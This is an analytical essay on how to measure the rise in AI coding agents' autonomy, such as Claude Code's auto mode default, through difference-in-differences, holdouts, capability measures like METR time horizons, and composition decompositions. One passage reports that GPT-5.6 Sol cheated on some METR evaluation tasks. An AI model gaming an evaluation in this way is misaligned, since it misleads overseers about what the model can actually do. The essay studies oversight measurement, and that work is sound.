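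Enterprise customers may well break the assumption. An individual on the Pro plan can change modes at any time, whereas a large company may want a security review first and then move everyone at once. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees through a central setting. A few such decisions can produce sudden steps in the Enterprise figures that don't appear in the Pro figures. Enterprise administrators also knew from 7 August that their own default would soon change, and Anthropic invited them to turn auto mode on early. Some presumably did, and others may have locked it out. Either way, the announcement affected the comparison group.

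An analyst can partly test the assumption by checking whether the groups moved together in the months before August. The analyst can also pretend that the switch happened on some date in late July and estimate its effect using only data from before the announcement. That estimate should be close to zero. Passing both checks makes the assumption more believable, but the groups could still have begun to diverge in August for some other reason.

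### Six crowded weeks

Anthropic kept changing Claude Code while the comparison between plans was possible. These are the changes in its announcement and release notes that seem most likely to disturb an estimate:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Who it reached |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Auto mode's classifier becomes free | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team |
| 13 August | Most helper agents start to run in the background | Interactive sessions |
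| 17 August | Sessions resume by themselves when a usage limit resets | Subscribers with such limits |
| 26 August | Prompts for shell commands offer a one-key switch to auto mode | People who still see prompts |
| 28 August | Opus 5 becomes the default model | Enterprise customers who pay per seat |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 replaces Fable 5 as the default Fable model | Users of Fable models |
| 19 September | Auto mode's classifier becomes free | Enterprise, API and cloud platforms |
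| 22 September | Opus 5.5 comes out, and Opus replaces Sonnet as the default model on some plans | Opus users; Pro and Team Standard |

Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect of a new model only if both groups adopt it at the same rate and react in the same way. Several of these changes reached one group much more than the other. The one-key switch of 26 August mostly affected the unchanged plans, where more people still saw prompts. It would have raised the auto-approve rate on those plans, making the estimated effect of the default too small. The model change of 22 September would make the estimate too large if Opus can work for longer than Sonnet, because it reached Pro and Team customers and its effect would be counted as part of the effect of auto mode.

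The length of the clean period depends on the indicator. For the auto-approve rate, it runs from 14 August to about 25 August, the day before the one-key switch. For the time agents spend working unattended, it ends on 17 August, when sessions began to resume automatically after a usage limit. Since 14 August was a Friday, that leaves one weekend. Helper agents also complicate the measurement of unattended time, because the main agent's turn can end while its helpers are still working in the background.

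Analysts can use the extension to all plans in September to check the August result. A similar jump on the Enterprise plan on 28 September would make coincidence an unlikely explanation for the first jump. But Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, the new default Sonnet model on its API, in the same update. Pro and Max users are also a poor comparison group for September if their own rate is still climbing because of the August change. Subtracting that climb would make the effect on Enterprise customers look too small.

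Because of these overlaps, the eight-point rise on the unchanged plans in the invented example is not necessarily unplanned. In the real product, a similar rise could come from the free classifier, the one-key switch or the new models, all of which Anthropic decided on. After the effect of one decision is subtracted, most of the remaining rise may come from other decisions.

### People who decline the default

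Some users on the changed plans turned auto mode off or never received it. It is safer to keep them in the comparison and group every user by assigned plan. Dropping them would bring back self-selection, since the users who kept the new default are probably those whom auto mode suits. With everyone included, the comparison measures the effect of changing the default across all users on those plans, including those whose behavior didn't change.

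To estimate the effect on the sessions that the default did move, divide:

effect per moved session = effect across all sessions ÷ effect on the share of sessions in auto mode

Suppose the average turn lengthens by 3.7 minutes more on the changed plans than on the unchanged ones, and the share of sessions in auto mode rises by 37 percentage points more. Then auto mode lengthens the average turn by 3.7 ÷ 0.37, or 10 minutes, in the sessions that the new default moved. This holds only if the default lengthened turns solely by putting more sessions into auto mode. The estimate does not apply to enthusiasts who had switched in the spring, because the August change did not move them.

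Auto mode removes prompts and also nudges Claude to ask fewer clarifying questions, so even a perfect estimate of its effect would measure these changes together. To learn how much the nudge contributes to longer turns, Anthropic would have to test it separately, for instance by giving some users auto mode without it.

### Changes that outsiders cannot date

Both methods require the date of each change and the group of users it reached. Part of Claude Code's behaviour depends on feature flags, which are settings that Anthropic's servers send to installed copies of the program. Flags let the company turn a function on for only some users without releasing a new version. On 10 August Anthropic fixed a fault that had caused the program to evaluate flags without the user's subscription tier, which means that flags can differ between plans. The effect of an unannounced flag that reached only the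 Pro plan in mid-August would look exactly like an effect of the new default.

Small edits to the model's instructions can have similar effects. On 25 August, Anthropic stopped listing the permitted network addresses in the instructions for sandboxed commands, which run in a restricted environment, so that Claude would attempt a connection instead of treating an unlisted address as off limits. The edit makes the agent slightly more likely to try actions that might be blocked, and outsiders know about it only because Anthropic mentioned it in the release notes.

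Organisations can sometimes spot a break in their own logs. *AMD AI Director's Data*, an article on aiproductivity.ai, describes an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions by an AI director at the chip company AMD. The number of files Claude read before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, which the article attributes to a "silent" change by Anthropic. The fall matters for oversight because an agent that reads fewer files checks less before it acts. But logs from one organisation cannot establish the cause by themselves, since Anthropic may have changed an instruction or a setting, and the engineers may also have started giving Claude different work.

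Since 6 November, users have been able to stop Claude Code from fetching flags, so that every function uses its built-in default. An outside tester could run the same tasks many times with flag fetching on and off. A consistent difference would show that flags affect behaviour on that account, though not which flag is responsible. The test would not detect changes that Anthropic makes to the model itself.

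### Holding some users back at random

A developer can avoid most of these problems by deciding at random who gets a change first. In a staged rollout, the developer gives the change to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then half, then everyone. If the order is random, users still waiting are a fair comparison group for those who already have the change. The developer can also measure slower effects with a holdout group, a small random set of users who go without the change for longer.

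The estimate is then a simple difference between the two groups. Suppose a company has 100,000 eligible users and holds back 2,000 of them. A month later, 80% of the users with the new default ran their latest session without per-action approval, compared with 43% of the holdout group. The effect is 37 points. Its standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 98,000 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 2,000)

or about 1.1 points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 2 points either way. The calculation counts users and not sessions, because one person's sessions tend to resemble each other and a few heavy users could otherwise make the result look more certain than it is.

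Randomisation works here because a new model, a school holiday or a hidden edit to the instructions reaches both groups alike. Both groups also have about the same proportion of early adopters and of people who would reject the default. The company doesn't have to assume parallel trends, because random assignment makes the groups comparable.

Colleagues share settings and habits, so an engineer in the holdout group may copy a teammate who has the new mode. Assigning whole organisations at random reduces this problem but leaves far fewer units to compare. Other experiments running at the same time can also change what the new default does, although independent random assignment keeps them from favouring one group. A month-long holdout can't show what people will do after a year.

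Anthropic rolled out the auto mode default in stages that were planned rather than randomized, so outsiders need difference-in-differences to study it. Neither of the company's August posts reports a holdout group, and the experiment with paid testers did not assign real users to one default or the other.

Outsiders sometimes learn that a staged rollout is under way. For example, Anthropic's release notes described a tool for running Windows PowerShell commands as "progressively rolling out". But outsiders cannot use such a notice for measurement without a list of who received the tool and when. Developers have reasons to keep these lists private, since they contain customer data and can expose unfinished plans.

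Outside researchers may gain slightly more access to usage data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the researchers analysed the aggregate results. The company acknowledges that its publications often address its own questions rather than those of other researchers. Researchers could use the same arrangement to study a default change without exposing anyone's sessions. Anthropic would need to publish how it assigned users, how many it held back from the change, and weekly averages for each group.

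Large customers could run their own experiment without waiting for that. An administrator can set the starting mode centrally, so a company with enough engineers could randomly assign some teams to auto mode and others to Manual mode, then compare their logs after a few weeks. The result would apply only to that company and its kind of work but, unlike either of Anthropic's published figures, it would not depend on who had chosen auto mode.

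## Gains in model capability

A better model can raise autonomy even if no settings change. People correct it less often, it asks fewer questions, and they start to give it work they would once have done themselves. The developer may well have intended this. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement for a new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, that "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". Releasing that model was a deliberate product decision about autonomy, whether or not any permission setting changed. But a developer could also train a model only to write better code and find out afterwards that people let it work alone for longer.

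### Fewer errors, fewer questions, harder tasks

Suppose each action an agent takes has a 2% chance of being a mistake needing human correction. The agent then finishes a 10-action job without help 82% of the time and a 100-action job 13% of the time. If a new model halves the error rate to 1%, the first figure rises slightly to 90%, while the second nearly triples to 37%. A capability gain can therefore lengthen the longest turns and leave the median almost unchanged. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents catch some of their own mistakes and one error often leads to another.

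OpenAI's figures for research tasks have a similar pattern. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, a larger proportional gain.

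Sorting tasks by difficulty makes this better evidence of capability than a plain average, because a shift toward easier work can't produce the rise by itself. But the sorting is rough. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a language model estimate from transcripts how long each task would take a person. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two to three of human estimates. Each of OpenAI's bands spans only a factor of two, so errors of that size would put many tasks in the wrong band. The software around the model and the staff's skill in directing it may also have improved between March and October.

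Even a much better model will still ask some questions. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude classify why it stopped work in half a million turns. In 35% of cases it stopped to have the user choose between approaches, in 13% the request was vague or incomplete, and in 12% it lacked a password or other access. A better model could settle some of those choices itself but would still need the access. Claude also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so users who respond to a better model by setting harder tasks may get as many questions as before.

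People seem to be giving AI harder tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports a nearly tenfold rise in the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users who gave Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. By May, the share had reached 25.6% of sampled users, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, which credits a combination of stronger models and new product features.

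This measure also rises when people use the product more. If one request in 200 exceeds eight hours, a user who sends 10 requests has about a 5% chance of including at least one, and a user who sends 60 has a 26% chance. Heavier use alone could thus produce a fivefold rise. The share of all requests that exceed eight hours would be a better guide.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a less direct sign that errors fell. Across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Part of the fall came from growth in writing and data analysis, which rose from about 10% of sessions to 20%. Without those sessions, the share spent fixing code still fell from about 37% to 24%. Over the same months, the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%.

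### Why a better model can shorten turns

A more capable model often finishes sooner. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared the two models in Codex and found that Astra scored slightly higher with a third of the tokens (the small chunks of text a model processes).

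Developers can also run the same model faster. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast as the ordinary version. If a one-hour turn consists of 40 minutes generating text and 20 minutes waiting for tests, Fast Mode cuts it to 36 minutes, although the agent does the same work. Subagents, which are helper agents that work in parallel, also shorten turns. Three of them can finish three 20-minute jobs in 20 minutes instead of an hour.

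Turn duration is roughly the number of actions in sequence multiplied by the average time per action. If a better model takes 50% more actions before it stops but needs half as long for each, turns get 25% shorter even though the agent does more without its user. Counting actions per prompt removes the effect of speed. Anthropic found that Claude Code took an average of around 10 actions per prompt between October and April, and sometimes over 100. But this count can also mislead, because a more efficient model may need fewer actions for the same job.

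### The turn-duration study

In Anthropic's study of interactive Claude Code sessions, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the end of September 2025 to over 45 in early January 2026. This increase describes a very small part of the product's use. The median stayed near 45 seconds, ranging from 40 to 55, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. Anthropic considered this stability normal for a fast-growing product, since new users tend to give the agent less freedom. Another possible reason, from the error arithmetic above, is that a more reliable model makes little difference to a job of a few actions.

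The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, and the figure was about 42 minutes at publication in February. The number of users had doubled since January, and Anthropic suggested that this larger, more varied group had changed the distribution. It also suggested that people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work tasks. The models had presumably not become less capable, so something other than capability can move this indicator by several minutes within weeks.

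Anthropic found that among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, and Claude's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. A better model should produce both changes, but the intervention average covers all sessions, while the success rate covers only those Claude classified as the most difficult. Staff may also have learned to write better instructions, or started more short sessions that gave them less to correct.

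### Can a smooth rise rule out capability?

Anthropic argued that if autonomy depended purely on capability, measured autonomy should jump at each model launch. It rose smoothly across releases, so the company inferred that other factors, such as users' growing trust, also contributed. This conclusion is modest, because capability could still account for most of the rise. Even so, the argument assumes that people adopt each new model and discover what it can do almost immediately.

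These were the main releases around the time of the rise:

| Date | Model | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Checkpoints, which let users undo the agent's edits |
| 15 October | Claude Haiku 4.5 | |
| 20 October | | Claude Code on the web; a sandbox in which commands need fewer prompts |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | |

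The rise begins at about the launch of Sonnet 4.5, so there is almost no earlier trend to compare it with. Opus 4.6 came out after the rise had ended. Few people would choose Haiku, Anthropic's small, fast model, for their longest jobs. The claim that the curve is smooth across releases therefore depends largely on the launch of Opus 4.5 alone.

A single jump in capability can also look like a steady climb. Imagine that the one-in-a-thousand turn lasts 25 minutes with an old model and 45 with a new one. Users switch at an even pace over eight weeks, and each one's turns lengthen on the day of the switch. Assume too that among long turns, the share exceeding a given length halves whenever that length doubles. The figure for all users is then

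25 × (1 − w) + 45 × w

where w is the share of turns that run on the new model.

| Weeks after launch | Turns on the new model | One turn in a thousand exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 25% | 30 minutes |
| 4 | 50% | 35 minutes |
| 6 | 75% | 40 minutes |
| 8 | 100% | 45 minutes |

The curve rises by two and a half minutes a week without a jump, even though the model is the only cause. If people also need a few weeks to learn which jobs they can now hand over, the rise lasts longer.

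Anthropic's chart shows a seven-day average, which blurs jumps further, but this matters less than frequent product updates. Averaging would turn an overnight jump of 20 minutes into a rise of about 3 minutes a day for a week, which would still look steep on a chart covering three months. Frequent updates can fill in the gaps between model launches with a series of small improvements. Anthropic says that the efficiency of Claude Code improves daily.

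Anthropic could reasonably reply that the people responsible for the longest turns are probably enthusiasts, who tend to try a new model in its first days. In the invented example, if 60% of turns moved to the new model in the first week, the figure would jump by 12 minutes that week, and the chart would show it. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how quickly its heaviest users switched.

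The newsletter Latent Space described a less smooth pattern in the same chart, with a dip when the number of users doubled and then a rebound with the release of Opus 4.6. If the new model caused a rebound, at least one release had a visible effect. But the study appeared only 13 days after that release, and Anthropic's text mentions only the decline.

A better analysis would line up the data by the day each user first used the new model instead of by calendar date. In the invented example, the smooth climb would then appear as a single jump from 25 to 45 minutes. A rise caused by slowly growing trust would show no such jump. This method can still mislead if people switch models because they are about to start a big project, so the best users to study are those the company moved to the new model by changing a default.

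### Holding the model or the task fixed

An analyst can estimate how much of a rise did not come from better models by following one model version over time. If people who used Opus 4.5 in both December and February let it work for longer in February, a new model can't be the reason. The comparison has to follow the same people. Suppose that 20 heavy users of an old model average 40 minutes in their longest turns and 80 light users average 10, so the overall average is 16 minutes. If the heavy users leave for a newer model, the average on the old one drops to 10, even though the light users still use it the same way.

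An agent can change even when its model version stays the same. The lower reasoning default and the bug of spring 2026 both changed how Claude Code behaved without a new model. The analyst therefore needs a record of the settings, instructions and program version as well as the model version.

Comparing users of the old and new models in the same week removes the effects of holidays and of updates that reach everyone. But people on the old model differ from those on the new one. Some work for organisations that must test a model before adopting it, some want to save money, and others have simple tasks that the old model can handle. One person may also use a cheap model for small jobs and an expensive one for large jobs. The expensive model will then have longer turns even if it is no better at working alone. Randomly choosing who gets the new model first would solve both problems.

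In its June 2026 report, Anthropic used a regression to compare sessions that were alike in other respects, including model family, and check that more expert users get more actions out of each prompt whichever model they use. If the same regression showed actions per prompt still rising from month to month among sessions with the same model, kind of work and task value, Anthropic would have evidence of a rise that better models do not explain. The analysis should use exact model versions, because a family such as Opus spans several.

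The most direct way to measure capability is to replay a fixed set of tasks with the old and new models inside the same scaffold, as Artificial Analysis did when it ran both OpenAI models in Codex. When a company improves the model and the scaffold together, the analyst needs to test all four combinations of old and new model with old and new scaffold. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra alongside a faster version of the Codex software. Together they made the agent complete web tasks 1.9 times as fast, but that figure does not separate the model's effect from the software's.

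Here is an invented set of results for the share of tasks that an agent finishes without help:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 45% |
| New model | 55% | 66% |

The new model adds 15 points in the old scaffold and 21 in the new one. The new scaffold adds 5 points with the old model and 11 with the new one. Together they add 26 points, 6 of which appear only when both are present, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between the model and the scaffold.

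In a replay, no user interrupts the agent, answers its questions or sets it a harder task, so the results can't show how much a new model changes what people ask for. The analyst has to check usage data to see whether the same users set harder tasks after they switch to the new model.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work an AI agent can do alone. It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time that a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. People attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, which in a simple form is

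P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, the point at which the agent should succeed half the time. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the chance is 80% for a one-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes, the example used in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

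The latest values are much less certain than the trend. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, but only to 31. Five of these take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and METR estimated its horizon at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

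Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer tasks for the November update. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they say those capabilities are getting harder to measure. Most human times for the new set of tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong.

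Multiplying a model's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An analyst attributing part of a rise in usage to capability can't assume that every tenfold increase in the horizon has the same effect.

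The horizon of nearly 5 hours for Opus 4.5 is measured in human working time, while the 42-minute turns in Claude Code are measured in machine time, so the gap between them doesn't show that people were using a small fraction of what the model could do. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent that took 40 minutes to do a task that takes a person five hours would be working at its full horizon. A 40-minute turn may also consist mainly of waiting for a slow test. To compare the two measures, an analyst would have to estimate how long a person would need for the work done in each turn.

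### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concluded that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It based this on the smooth rise in turn duration and on its own staff's falling interventions and rising success, but neither is strong evidence. Turn duration could have risen smoothly because people gradually adopted better models. The staff figures could have changed because models improved between August and December, with users giving each one about as much freedom as it could handle.

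Results from real work also suggest that tests overstate how much freedom models can handle. METR (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of a set of real programming tasks, but none of the solutions that staff reviewed could be merged without changes. That model is long out of date, but the problem persists. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

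According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people at OpenAI had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The investor Ramez Naam used company data to estimate how long a real work task can be for AI to complete it 80% of the time. Faisal reports Naam's estimates as about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher. Users who watch such agents closely may be judging them correctly.

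Some overhang is still likely in self-contained programming tasks that are easy to check. Claude Code users approved almost every permission prompt, so many of those pauses probably added nothing. But an agent can have unused ability in one kind of work and too much freedom in another, and the published data aren't enough to estimate either.

Anthropic could measure the overhang by keeping the model fixed and varying only how much freedom it has. For example, with users' permission, it could take sessions in which they interrupted Claude and rerun them from that point in a copy of the project, without the interruption. If reviewers who don't know which version is which find the uninterrupted work just as good, the interruption was unnecessary. The share of such cases would show how much more independence that model could have handled on those tasks.

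## Changes in who uses the product and for what

A change in the mix of users or tasks, known as a composition effect, can raise an autonomy indicator even if no user is delegating more to the AI. It can also hide an increase in delegation by all users.

### How the mix moves an average

Suppose new users of a programming agent auto-approve in 20% of their sessions, and experienced users in 40%. New users account for 40% of sessions, so the overall auto-approve rate is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 40, or 32%. The product then becomes popular, and new users' share of sessions rises to 70%. The overall rate falls to 26%, although nobody has changed how they work.

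Now suppose both groups also auto-approve more often, new users in 25% of sessions and experienced users in 48%. The overall rate is then 31.9%, and a chart of it looks flat.

| | Before | After, same habits | After, more auto-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users' share of sessions | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Rate among new users | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Rate among experienced users | 40% | 40% | 48% |
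| Overall rate | 32% | 26% | 31.9% |

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way to separate these effects in 1955. Demographers wanted to know how much of the gap between two populations' death rates came from differences in age, sex and race. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula. For a change over time, it is

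change in overall rate = Σ (change in share × average rate) + Σ (change in rate × average share)

Each sum runs over the groups, and each average is the midpoint of a group's values before and after. The first sum is the mix effect and the second is the behaviour effect. In the example:

1. New users' share rises by 0.3 and their average rate is 22.5%, which adds 6.75 points. Experienced users' share falls by 0.3 and their average rate is 44%, which takes away 13.2. The mix effect is −6.45 points.
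2. New users' rate rises by 5 points and their average share is 0.55, which adds 2.75. Experienced users' rate rises by 8 points and their average share is 0.45, which adds 3.6. The behaviour effect is +6.35 points.
3. Together they make −0.1, the fall from 32% to 31.9%.

Using midpoints is a convention. Weighting the mix effect by the old rates and the behaviour effect by the new shares gives −6.0 and +5.9. Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which can use the old values throughout and report the remainder as an interaction. That gives −6.0 for mix, +6.8 for behaviour and −0.9 for the interaction, which is negative because the group whose rate rose more also shrank.

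The calculation needs only each group's share and rate. Oaxaca and Sierminska note that researchers can therefore do it without individual records, which helps when privacy is a concern. An AI company could let outsiders check for composition effects by publishing a small table of these figures every month.

Giesecke and Jann, in *Decomposition methods*, describe the underlying question as counterfactual, such as what a country's death rate would be if it had another country's population. They add that people often don't interpret the results causally. That caution is justified for usage data because the behaviour effect is whatever remains after the mix effect, so it includes new defaults, better models and changes in the measure along with any change in people's habits. A large behaviour effect is therefore not evidence of unplanned drift.

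The amount of unsupervised work can also grow while the rate stays flat. If sessions in the example triple from 1,000 to 3,000, the number auto-approved rises from 320 to 957. That count matters as well as the rate to anyone worried about what agents might do unchecked.

### Newcomers can push an average either way

Composition effects can be large in real data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot, from April to September 2024. In daily random samples, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. This shift could easily be mistaken for people learning to give the chatbot harder work.

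Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 individual users and found that changes within users' own histories were about a third as large as changes across the whole population. They attribute the population trends to new users who differed from earlier adopters. The data concern a chatbot from 2024 and don't measure autonomy, but they show that a population trend can greatly overstate how much individuals change.

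In the invented example, newcomers lower the average, but Copilot's newcomers brought more complex tasks. At Anthropic, newer accounts on Claude.ai have a higher directive share, while newer users of Claude Code tend to give the agent less freedom. Rapid growth could therefore raise one of the company's indicators and lower another, so analysts can't use one standard correction for growth.

The mix of uses on Claude.ai changed between November 2025 and February 2026, which Anthropic attributed partly to an influx of more casual users. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations. The average US wage for the kind of work people brought fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, mostly because simple factual questions became more common and coding less common. The small rise in the autonomy score over the same months may have come from this change in mix. To find out, an analyst would need separate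 scores for work, personal and coursework conversations in both months.

Public datasets have their own mix of users. WildChat is a large collection of chats from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson found that it over-represents heavy users and that its later months contain many near-identical automated prompts. More complex research tasks became more common in Copilot but less common in WildChat. An outsider who used WildChat to study how ordinary people delegate could easily get the direction of a trend wrong.

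### Claude Code compared with chat and Cowork

The same kind of decomposition can break down a gap between two products at one time. In June 2026, Anthropic published such a comparison of Claude Code with chat and Cowork combined. A classifier sorted conversations by their main output, such as an explanation, a report or an app, and Claude rated each conversation on the five-point autonomy scale.

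Claude Code's average was 0.37 points higher, the equivalent of 37 in every 100 conversations moving up one point. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more for the same kind of output, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs.

| Comparison | Claude Code's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 0.37 |
| Part due to more delegation on the same kinds of output | about 0.25 |
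| Part due to a different mix of outputs | about 0.12 |
| Scripts and code snippets only | 0.53 |
| Conversations with Sonnet models only | 0.26 |

Claude Code scored higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output shown, so the gap does not depend on a few unusual tasks. The clearest example is blog posts and articles, for which the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth and the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Anthropic describes the requests as similar.

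A single prompt, however, may come from someone who trusts the agent with the whole article, from someone who has already written detailed notes and style rules into the project's files, or from a script that starts Claude Code without anyone present. In another June report, Anthropic found that a typical interactive session had about four turns. It excluded non-interactive use, which it noted was a substantial share of activity.

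Claude's ratings could also add to the gap, because a transcript full of file edits and commands may look more autonomous than a chat, even when the user left the same decisions to Claude. Comparing the scores with human ratings for each product would show whether this happens.

Combining chat with Cowork probably makes the difference between chatting and using an agent look too small, because Cowork is an agent too. If Cowork supplied a fifth of the combined conversations and scored as high as Claude Code, the gap between Claude Code and chat alone would be 0.37 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.46 points.

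### Product or model?

Better models could also explain the gap. Opus, Anthropic's more capable and expensive family of models, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Anthropic therefore compared only the conversations that used Sonnet in each group and still found a gap of 0.26 points. It concluded that the product likely matters more than the model.

The Sonnet comparison is good evidence that greater use of Opus can't explain the whole gap. But it doesn't show that the product causes 0.26 points and the model the other 0.11, because restricting the comparison to Sonnet also changes the people and tasks in it. According to Anthropic, 51% of usage by paying Claude.ai customers in February ran on Opus. If that was still roughly true in the June data, most of the non-Opus chats came from free accounts. The Sonnet comparison may therefore set many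 casual chat users against programmers who chose a cheaper model for routine work.

People choose the product for the job. Software development made up only 8.7% of Cowork sessions in May, according to Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), because developers mostly write code in Claude Code. Someone who opens a programming agent to write an article is probably used to delegating. They may want to give one instruction and leave, and they might do the same in chat. Even the category "blog post" can include a personal essay that the writer wants to shape line by line and a release announcement that the agent can assemble from a project's records.

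Johnston and colleagues make a similar inference from differences among Codex users. They argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, usage should look alike wherever the same model is available. Because usage differs greatly between individuals, outside organisations and OpenAI's own staff, they conclude that context matters. That seems right, but "context" includes who the people are. OpenAI's staff know the models unusually well and have no usage limits, so other people given the same software might not use it in the same way.

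An experiment could separate the product's effect from people's choices. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*, chat and Cowork are now in one place on the web and on desktop. Anthropic could randomly vary which one opens first and compare the autonomy scores of everyone in each group, whether or not they switched to the other. The difference would estimate the effect of steering people toward an agent, but only for Cowork and only for people without a firm preference.

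The shared home also shows that a deliberate product decision can cause a composition effect. Anthropic announced it with the words "Delegating is now as easy as asking," so it plainly expected people to delegate more. If more work moves from chat to Cowork as a result, the combined autonomy score may rise through the change in mix alone.

### How finely to divide the groups

The result of a decomposition depends on which groups the analyst compares. In the invented example, new and experienced users both auto-approved more often, which gave a behaviour effect of 6.35 points. Suppose the analyst now also separates sessions that build something new from sessions that fix existing code:

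| | Building | Fixing | Building's share before | Building's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users' auto-approve rate | 30% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| Experienced users' auto-approve rate | 60% | 20% | 50% | 70% |

The four rates in the table stay the same. New users' overall rate rises from 20% to 25%, and experienced users' from 40% to 48%, only because both do more building. When the same sessions are split into four groups instead of two, the behaviour effect is zero and the mix effect is −0.1.

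Which division is better depends on the question. If the question is whether people trust the agent more with the same work, the four-group division correctly shows that they don't. But people also hand over more when they give the agent more ambitious jobs. An analyst who divides the data by task will count that as a change in the mix of tasks and may wrongly conclude that nothing important happened.

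Claude Code's task mix has changed enough for this to matter. Anthropic reported that between October 2025 and April 2026, deploying, configuring and running software grew from 14% to 21% of sessions, while the share spent fixing code fell sharply. It also found that Claude takes about 5 actions per prompt in typical sessions with novices and 12 with experts, or 140% more. Among sessions with the same kind of work, value, month, occupation and model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% to the number of actions. If those steps compound, the adjusted gap is only about 41%, so much of the raw difference seems to come from the work experts do and the models they use.

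Dividing the data further helps only up to a point, because small groups have noisy rates and a new kind of task has no earlier rate to compare with. But broad categories can hide changes in what people use the product for. A third of Cowork sessions fall under "business process and operations", partly because Anthropic's list of 20 categories has no separate entries for marketing, finance or human resources. A shift from reconciling accounts to writing onboarding checklists would not show up, because both tasks fall under that category.

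Errors in sorting sessions also make part of a change in mix look like a change in behaviour. In the first version of the example, new users' share of sessions grows to 70% and nobody's behaviour changes. If a classifier puts one session in ten in the wrong group, the calculation gives a mix effect of −3.7 points and a behaviour effect of −2.3, when the true figures are −6 and zero. Cowork's category shares shifted around 11 May 2026 in a way that Anthropic thought was consistent with a change in labelling, so Anthropic used only data from after the shift.

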